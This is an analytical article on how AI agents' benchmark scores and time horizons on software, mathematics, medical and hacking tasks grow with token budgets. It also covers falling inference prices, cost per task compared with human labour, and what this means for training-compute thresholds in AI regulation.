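The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed between models, with a spread almost as large as the average gain. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, probably because the oldest could do few of the 32 steps and the newest had already done most of them.

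McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has levelled off if its growth at the limit is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They calculate the growth from the last doubling:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

A curve that rises by 0.2 points in the last doubling has a growth of 0.2 / 0.30 = 0.7 and counts as flat. The test is sensitive because there are so few tasks. A FrontierMath curve for one condition is based on 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and makes the curve count as rising. The study is therefore stronger evidence that HealthBench has levelled off than that FrontierMath is still rising.

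### A 25% gain in software tasks

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarized these results for a wider audience. According to the summary, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, and a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. The post doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

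The gains of 22% on Humanity's Last Exam and 25% on the software benchmarks are almost certainly relative. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so the part of that gain after 1 million tokens can't be 22 points. A relative gain of 22% would take the average score from about 34% to its final 42%, which is consistent with the 11.9-point total. On the software benchmarks, where the models averaged about 66% at the token limit, a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points.

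Most of that improvement occurs below the largest budgets already in use. TerminalBench sets time limits from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, depending on the task, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. Tests with budgets near 0.9 million tokens considerably underestimate what the models can do, but the underestimate is very small near 7.3 million.

### Work the agent can check

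According to AISI, the differences arise because computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. A model giving medical advice can't test its answer this way, and generating more text gives it no new information about the patient.

The results support this only in part. SWE-Bench Pro agents can also run code, but nearly doubling their budget added 0.3 points. Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, but the larger budget still added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 points when the software told them whether each answer was right. Further submissions raised the success rate over the first answer by 25.2 points with that feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have solved by trying each option.

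Feedback made a smaller but clear difference on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, the lack of a significant difference may be because the agents could already learn a lot by running commands.

Repeated submission also raised scores on HealthBench, by 14 points on a pass-or-fail version of the score. This is consistent with the flat curve because models made most of that gain within three submissions, which probably fit within the first 16,000 tokens.

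These curves may overstate what real users would get. Even without feedback, a run gets credit if any of its submissions is right, although neither the model nor a user would know which one to choose. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that found the right answer kept it. The feedback curves are realistic where a user has good tests or a proof checker. For other work, a curve based on the last submission is closer to what the user would get.

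The protocol may also cause some of the levelling off. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model repeated itself, and very few used up their token budget. A larger budget can't help these runs, but software that pushed the agent towards new approaches might.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, which assumes a verifier that can identify the right answer. The last column gives the total budget at which the ten runs began to do better than the single run.

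| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10M tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10M tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30M tokens |

Dividing the budget among several runs does little harm on questions that take one short answer, and each new run gives the system another chance to get it right. But if a software task needs 2 million tokens, none of ten runs limited to 1 million tokens each can finish it. A lenient judge model could also have inflated the figures for ten runs. But on Humanity's Last Exam, stronger judges found only one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

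Newer models gained less from splitting the inference budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one.

Studies of longer tasks have reached different conclusions about whether an agent should continue a run or restart. ByteDance's Seed team gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* (2026) and found that one continuous run did better than independent restarts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first but eventually fell behind independent sampling with the same number of tokens. It recommends using the point where progress slows to decide when to start a new session. The tasks differ, and EdgeBench agents received detailed feedback that a restarted agent would lose. Continuing a run seems to be a good use of tokens as long as the agent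 keeps learning from it.

### Why equal gains multiply the cost

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This relationship is called log-linear, because it gives a straight line when the token axis is logarithmic:

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

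The slope b is the number of points the success rate gains per tenfold increase in tokens. Raising the success rate by g points therefore takes 10^(g/b) times as many tokens, whatever the starting point.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grew by a factor of 25 and the success rate by 25 points, so b is about 18 and each doubling adds 5.4 points. Doubling the budget from 2 million tokens takes 2 million more, while doubling it from 50 million takes 50 million more for the same 5.4 points. Reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

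The average score can follow a straight line of this kind even if no single task does. If ten tasks need 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 million tokens, each doubling of the budget solves exactly one more task and adds ten points. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, supports this explanation with results from two agent evaluations. It is apparently the follow-up that AISI had promised. Successful runs on the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so each task has a fairly steep S-shaped curve. The average is smooth because it combines tasks that need very different numbers of tokens.

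The line has to bend eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The *EdgeBench* team fitted its average scores with an S-curve over the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the agent would reach, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β is the steepness. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 1, the score is 12 after half an hour, 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four, 48 after eight and 53 after 16. The doublings add 8, 10, 10, 8 and 5 points, so anyone who measured only the middle of this curve would see an almost straight line. The S-curve had an average error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. Some of this difference arises because the S-curve has one more adjustable parameter.

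When a success rate is close to 100%, a large improvement can add only a few percentage points. METR suggests counting orders of magnitude in the error rate instead. For example, an increase from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it removes nine tenths of the failures.

To choose a practical budget, AISI recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. This is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already gone wrong. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

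### Longer human tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens. The two quantities followed a power law, in which one is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent, with a fitted exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0.

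The post doesn't say whether the exponent applies to human time or to tokens. With the lower value, 0.7, an hour-long task needs about 18 times as many tokens as a one-minute task if tokens grow with human time to the power 0.7, and about 350 times as many if human time grows with tokens to the power 0.7. AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, which fits the second reading much better. On that reading, a task that takes a person eight times as long needs between 8 and 20 times as many tokens.

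A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. However, the fit includes only tasks that some agent solved within its budget. It excludes long tasks that need more tokens than any agent had, so the number of tokens needed may rise faster with task length than indicated by the fit.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that using more tokens should count as inference scaling when the task is the same, but not when the task is longer. If a 20-hour job takes ten times as many tokens as a two-hour job, the agent's cost relative to a person's has not changed. AISI's curves combine the two effects, because a higher token limit lets agents finish larger tasks as well as spend longer on small ones.

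Comparisons between agents and people should also account for how much time each had. On PaperBench, which tests the ability to reproduce machine-learning papers, researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as much time, as joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*.

### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a stated probability. To estimate it, evaluators fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, for example

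success probability = 1 / (1 + (h/h₅₀)^k)

where h is the human time, h₅₀ the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k the steepness. If h₅₀ is eight hours and k is 1, the model's 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two.

AISI uses the 80% horizon for its hacking tasks. It can calculate the horizon for any budget from the same runs by counting every run that did not succeed within that budget as a failure. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from about two hours to about 14 hours.

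That sevenfold rise for 20 times the tokens is close to the eightfold rise the power law would predict if human time grows with tokens to the power 0.7. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, in a separate measurement by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 to 10 million tokens.

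The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said that the longest task in the set took 12 hours and that only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. The May post also said that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The later estimate uses a fit with a penalty that keeps the curve within reasonable bounds, and may depend partly on that penalty.

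Task length is also a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of two hours unless models fail at some much shorter tasks. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its estimate for The Last Ones rose from 14 hours in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) to about 20 hours a few months later.

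The evaluator's token budget also affects estimates of the pace of progress. For models released in the year before July 2026, horizons grew about 60% faster on a logarithmic scale when AISI measured them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on the AISI post gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The trend was steeper at the larger budget because the extra tokens multiplied the horizons of newer models by a larger factor. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor would have left the slope unchanged.

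### What newer models do with a larger budget

To find out what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues measured three quantities separately for each task. Reach is whether a model solves the task in at least two runs, reliability is how often it succeeds on tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. They used significantly fewer tokens on four of the six. Most of the progress therefore came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently.

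Once newer models had begun to solve tasks, their performance rose more steeply with additional tokens than that of older models on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but barely more steeply on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent trend in the gain per token across model generations, although the largest useful budget kept growing. It also found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period.

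The averages also obscure tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. AISI reports that these make up roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A business that replaces its model should therefore repeat the test on its own tasks, even if the new model's average curve is higher at every budget.

Tests of models released since April 2026 are narrower in scope. *EdgeBench* included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its S-curves fitted both closely. *OpenRUA* (2026), which used coding agents to control robots, found diminishing returns from longer runs, with large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of the three models compared but the highest cost per success, at $93.3 against $18.9 and $11.2 for the other two. More reasoning at each step can make the whole task cheaper. Raising GPT-6 Astra's effort setting increased its typical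 output per turn from 90 to 122 tokens but lowered the average cost of an episode from $11.8 to $10.0.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Measuring full curves takes a lot of computation. Five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, could use almost 27 billion tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens each, or 20 million in total, were enough to distinguish one model generation from the next. But they could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which an evaluator concerned about dangerous abilities needs to know.

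*EdgeBench* predicted average scores at 12 hours from the first 6.5 hours, with errors below one point. This is a short extrapolation on a logarithmic axis, since going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling, while AISI's step from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is more than four. The predictions worked only for averages over many tasks, because progress on a single task often stalled for hours and then jumped.

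## Estimating the effect on capability growth

A method that saves tokens lets a model achieve more on the same budget, but capability doesn't necessarily grow faster afterwards. A one-time saving raises capability once, and growth then continues at its old rate. Growth stays faster only if further savings continue to be made, or if the method helps more as budgets rise.

### One jump or faster growth

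Suppose a model's time horizon H depends on its token budget B through

H = c × B^e

where c stands for the quality of the model and e for how strongly the horizon responds to extra tokens. A method that does the same work with a fifth of the tokens has the same effect as a budget five times as large, so it multiplies H by 5^e. It does this at every budget, but only once.

If developers find a further saving of a factor s each year, the savings compound and the horizon grows by an extra factor of s^e per year.

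A method could also raise e itself. Raising e from 0.65 to 0.75, with the horizon unchanged at some reference budget, would make the horizon 26% longer at ten times that budget and 58% longer at a hundred times. Growth would then stay faster for as long as budgets kept rising. Similarly, in the training experiments on looped models, weight sharing changed the computation needed by a nearly constant factor, while the advantage of the boundary operator grew with the budget.

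Most adaptive methods offer one-time savings with a limit, though savings of different kinds multiply. Ouro's exit gate reduces computation by a factor of 1.6 when it cuts the average from four loops to 2.5. A perfect gate could reduce it by at most a factor of four, because every token needs at least one loop.

Newer models seem to have a higher e, because AISI found a steeper frontier trend at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This result compares models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one method. Notes prepared offline seem to lower e, because their advantage disappeared at large token budgets.

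### A fivefold saving in AISI's figures

With such notes, models reached the same accuracy on altered mathematics problems with about a fifth of the online tokens. AISI's time horizons for hacking tasks give a rough idea of what a saving of this size would be worth to agents:

1. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. That is 7 times the horizon for 20 times the tokens.
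2. The exponent e is therefore ln 7 / ln 20 = 0.65.
3. A fivefold saving multiplies the horizon by 5^0.65 = 2.8, which would take a two-hour horizon to 5.7 hours.
4. A factor of 2.8 is 1.5 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. At that pace, the saving is worth about seven months of progress.

The saving is equivalent to less time when everything else improves faster. For models released in the year before July 2026, reported doubling times at the larger budget were 40 to 50 days, so 1.5 doublings would take only two to two and a half months.

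The factor of 2.8 also depends on which measurement sets the exponent. The next table gives the alternatives, all calculated from figures in the previous section.

| Basis of the estimate | Exponent e | Horizon after a fivefold saving |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most capable models (2 to 14 hours) | 0.65 | 2.8 times |
| AISI, one recent model (40 minutes to 4 hours) | 0.60 | 2.6 times |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex (3.1 to 10.5 hours) | 0.76 | 3.4 times |
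| Power law, if human time grows with tokens to the power 0.7–1.0 | 0.7–1.0 | 3.1–5 times |
| Power law, if tokens grow with human time to the power 0.7–1.0 | 1.0–1.4 | 5–10 times |

The power law gives higher values because it describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. It shows how much longer a task could be if tokens were the only obstacle, but agents also fail for other reasons. The power law can be read in two ways, and the reading that gives 3.1 to 5 times fits AISI's own examples much better.

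A one-time saving can look like an acceleration while developers are adopting it. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows 5.9 times in a year. If developers adopted the saving over one year, the horizon would grow 16.7 times, as if the doubling time had fallen to three months. The next year, growth would return to 5.9 times.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

The weakest assumption is that the fivefold saving applies to agents. That figure comes from mathematics problems that researchers had altered to allow preparation. In the one test on code repositories, the saving was at most about 1.5-fold, which lengthens the horizon by only 30%. That equals less than two months of progress at the slower pace and about two and a half weeks at the faster one.

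A method may also reach only part of the work. If it cuts a share s of the tokens to a fifth, the whole task needs

1 − s + s/5

of its former total. With s at one half, that is 60%, a saving of 1.7 times, and the horizon grows 1.4 times. This matters for agents because AISI's budgets include the text that an agent rereads at every turn, whereas the fivefold figure counts tokens that the model writes online.

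The calculation leaves out the cost of the tokens used for preparation. It treats e as constant, although capability curves flatten, and it relies on an estimate of 14 hours, which is longer than any task in AISI's May 2026 set. It also assumes that users spend what they save on harder work, but a user who keeps the money gets the same capability at a lower cost.

### How the saving compares with falling prices

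The price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly without any single large saving. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question with a version of OpenAI's o3. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

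If the price falls 13-fold a year, a fivefold fall takes ln 5 / ln 13 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The rate varies with the task, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. It also slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

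That explanation means part of the fall reflects lower profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They then looked only at models with public weights, which should sell for little more than they cost to run because any provider can offer them. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After dividing out hardware improvements, which cut costs by 30% a year, they attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

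*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the list price per token across all models on sale, adjusted for their capability. This adjusted price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The whole fall came from new models that were more capable at similar prices, and the adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. By October, Phillips (2026) was reporting in *The AI boom has a new complication* that token prices had fallen sharply in recent months.

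| Measure | Yearly fall | Time for a fivefold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 75 times | 4.5 months |
| Roodman and Bye, overall | 13 times | 7.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, overall | 5–10 times | 8–12 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7 times | 12.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3 times | 18 months |
| Zhu, list price per token | 1.7 times | 3.2 years |

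The figure for algorithms is the best comparison for a method that saves computation, because lower profit margins and better chips don't reduce the amount of computation a model does. By that measure, a true fivefold saving would equal a year and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The faster rates follow the cheapest model at a fixed score, so Zhu's slower rate doesn't refute them. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one. But Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

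A forecaster also can't simply add a fivefold saving to the price trend, because the trend may already include such savings. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens was more expensive. Such cost figures reflect both shorter reasoning and forward passes that use less compute. They probably don't reflect work done before the question arrives, because these benchmarks give the model the whole problem at once.

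### How much of past progress came from longer reasoning

If past capability gains depended on ever larger token budgets, growth could slow once users won't pay for more tokens. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued since 2025 that they largely did. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he divides the benefit of reinforcement learning into the improvement at an unchanged reasoning length and the improvement from reasoning for longer, which the training makes productive. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, he finds a gain of 6 percentage points from the first and 28 from the second, with reasoning up to 30 times as long, so longer reasoning accounts for 82% of the total. On GPQA Diamond, the gain at unchanged length was 9 points, still less than half of the total gain.

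The division is useful for estimating cost, because a user has to pay for the longer reasoning every time, but it is less useful for explaining what caused the gain. The model could not have made good use of the extra tokens without the training, so the 28 points depended on both.

Later generations of reasoning models have also improved at equal budgets. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models solved more tasks, and did so more consistently. On four of six benchmarks they also used fewer tokens per solution, even when compared only on tasks that every model could solve. The move to long reasoning may explain much of the first jump but not the improvements since.

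To test the role of spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a yearly trend to benchmark scores, then fitted it again with the cost of running the benchmark as a second variable. A weaker trend in the second fit means that part of the progress coincided with higher spending. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the yearly increase in the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68. The trend fell by only 15% on competition mathematics and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks for which the sample had only 13 data points.

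These are associations, and they depend on the choice of models. For the seven record-setting results on GPQA Diamond, including cost in the analysis did not change the trend. Still, the contrast between benchmarks weakens any general claim that progress came mainly from inference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and software benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model.

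### Whether more training could take over

Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that more reinforcement learning can't easily replace longer reasoning. The argument relies on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On one, about 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from around 33% to 66%. On the other, about 100 times more test-time compute raised it from around 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised the score by roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute, so matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute would take about 100² = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

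The result is very sensitive to the slopes. Taking the four scores literally gives 60/33 × 2 = 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times. If better training methods doubled the slope of the first chart, the figure would drop from 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI points to a study in which one training method had more than twice the slope of another, though at a much smaller scale. It adds that OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that OpenAI had little reason to use training compute efficiently while that compute was a small part of the total cost.

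However, Epoch AI agrees with Ord on the main mechanism. Reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, and hard tasks often need many steps. Ord argues, against those who expect training to take over, that training doesn't remove the running cost, because users must pay for the longer outputs to get the benefit.

### The cost of an agent's hour

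Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examines whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people they might replace. It defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a human would need for that task. If horizons and costs both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, forecasts based on horizons alone predict when agents will be able to do a task, which is well before using them for it is affordable.

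Ord used a METR chart that plots the time horizon of several models against the money spent on each task. Both axes are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. The one of these lines that just touches a model's curve marks the model's lowest hourly cost, which Ord calls the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

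At their sweet spots, models cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with at least $120 for a software engineer. Costs were far higher near the top of each curve. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and near the top of the curve.

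As GPT-5's budget per task rises from about $10 to $240, its horizon grows by a factor of 2.7. That corresponds to an exponent e of about 0.3, less than half the value in AISI's figures. For a model this close to its limit, a fivefold saving would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers few models. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive model, so their curves may overstate the costs. Some curves also jump at the end because the model answered only at the last moment.

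### Longer tasks or more expensive work

Redwood Research applies its distinction between longer tasks and inference scaling to Ord's argument. If a new model completes longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost, developers can repeat that gain without approaching the cost of human labour. A gain that comes from raising the fraction narrows the gap to human cost, which leaves less room for further gains of that kind. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but the curves in its argument are invented for illustration. Ord's hourly cost already accounts for task length, so the disagreement is empirical.

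A reanalysis of METR's records of individual runs gave different results from its chart. Successful runs on tasks near a model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across frontier models. The horizon also grew almost as fast with spending capped at a thirty-second of human cost as it did with no cap. The doubling time was no more than 3.3 months with the cap and about three months without it.

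The two methods differ because Ord's method divides a spending limit by a horizon. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on a successful run at a task of one to two hours, but its fitted horizon reaches that range only with a limit above $10. The higher limit lets the model finish some tasks of four hours or more, and these successes raise the fitted horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore assigns the cost of a long task to a short one. According to the reanalysis, this overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. Because this factor varies so much, it can also create a false trend.

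Counting only successful runs also biases the estimates, because the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the cheap ones. A business pays for failures too. At a success rate of 50%, it needs two attempts per success on average, so a figure of 3% becomes 6% even if failures cost no more than successes. Including failures raised the figures noticeably for OpenAI's early reasoning models but produced no upward trend. The prices were approximate because METR's data don't separate input tokens from output tokens.

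The test with spending limits is the most direct evidence on past growth, and it counts against Ord's explanation for METR's tasks. If rising expenditure relative to human labour had driven the longer horizons, a tight limit should have slowed the trend considerably, but it didn't. The result covers well-defined tasks, mostly in software, and doesn't extend to every kind of work. *When Agents Slow Down* found that on open-ended problems, agents had diminishing returns while human contestants' gains grew more than in proportion to their effort. On such work, an agent's cost relative to a person's would rise with the length of the task.

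### Whether a high cost lasts

Falling prices limit how long a new capability stays expensive. This answers a different part of Ord's argument, though it doesn't show what drove past growth. In an example from Epoch AI, an AI system can first do a task for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Ord accepts that costs fall and treats the gap as a delay between when a capability becomes possible and when it becomes affordable. The price trends give its approximate length. If a capability first appears at ten times the price users will pay, the delay is about 11 months with prices falling 13-fold a year and about 17 months with prices falling fivefold. These rates may not last. Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities, and notes that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones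 are less reliable in general than their benchmark scores suggest.

The best available performance has become more expensive despite falling inference prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a small improvement requires a hundred times as much inference, the cost of the best result still rises tenfold.

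In the discussion of his posts, Ord said he expects an appreciable slowdown more from 2027 on than in 2026, and that benchmarks run without regard to cost may not show it. Continued growth during 2026 in the time horizons METR measures therefore doesn't contradict his forecast. The trend under a fixed spending limit would be a better test.

### From cheaper attempts to better training

Reducing inference compute could affect the growth rate through training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts at each question. For a model with N parameters, generating a token is usually estimated to take 2N FLOPs and training on it another 6N. A method that cuts the compute for generating each token to a fifth, such as a very aggressive early exit, lowers the total from 8N to 6.4N and allows only 1.25 times as many attempts with the same compute. A method that makes attempts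 five times shorter reduces both generation and training compute, so it allows five times as many. The first method's gain may be larger in practice, because generating tokens one at a time uses chips inefficiently.

On the o1 chart, AIME scores rose by about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Five times as many attempts would add 16.5 × log₁₀ 5 = 11.5 points, if that slope is right and extra attempts are as useful as other extra compute. This gain would also occur only once, unless the better model leads to further savings.

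Distillation could turn it into a cycle:

1. Let the model work on hard questions with a large budget, and keep the answers that pass a check.
2. Train a new model on them, so that it reaches similar results with fewer tokens.
3. Give the new model a large budget and start again.

This procedure is known as iterated distillation and amplification. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes possible outcomes ranging from renewed gains from pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. The outcome depends on how the gain changes from one round to the next. If each gain is half the previous one, the total is at most twice the first gain. Growth accelerates only if later rounds bring larger gains than earlier ones.

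There is good evidence that a single round works. Developers routinely train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Neither Ord nor Epoch AI measured gains over successive rounds, so it is unclear whether the gains compound.

Rising costs can also slow training. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if harder tasks make each attempt and evaluation more expensive, developers get less feedback for the same money. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A fivefold saving equals about 13 months of growth in agent capacity.

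### Capability that depends on who can pay

When a larger budget gives better results, users who can spend more get more capability from the same model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best performance may become concentrated among organizations with large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that safety test results at high budgets show what well-funded groups could do with a model, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could do, including those who want to misuse it.

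Competition can quickly narrow the price gap between reasoning models and other models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models once cost 83 times as much per token as other models, but that within two quarters of DeepSeek-R1's release they cost about half as much. Reasoning models still write more tokens per task, so the gap narrowed less per task than per token.

Because prices are falling, tests at high budgets also help forecast what ordinary users will later be able to do. An ordinary user could afford an evaluator's run that costs 20 times their budget after about 14 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 22 months if they fall fivefold. A dangerous ability that appears only at 50 million tokens may be too expensive for most people to use when a model is released but affordable within two years.

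### What training-compute thresholds miss

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. These rules work well if training compute predicts what a model can do.

Test-time compute weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can have a time horizon of 2 hours on one test-time budget and 14 hours on another, with the same training compute. Adding the compute used on a single task to the training total would not solve this, because the amount is too small. By the 2N rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs to process 50 million tokens, a millionth of the EU's threshold. A small model trained on a large one's reasoning can also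 gain much of the large model's ability while staying below a threshold, unless the threshold counts the large model's compute too.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord argues that the consequences depend on where developers use the extra computation. If they use it mainly to serve customers, the first models to match human abilities would have less impact, because running many copies would be expensive. Publishing or stealing a model's weights would also matter somewhat less, since whoever has them must still pay to run the model. If developers use the computation inside the company to train better models, the effects are harder to predict, and much of the progress could happen before they release anything.

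Training-compute thresholds are still somewhat useful because larger token budgets eventually stop helping. MIRI found this for models from every period it examined. A regulator could keep training compute as a first filter and then require tests at several token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same range of budgets whenever the results inform safety or policy decisions.
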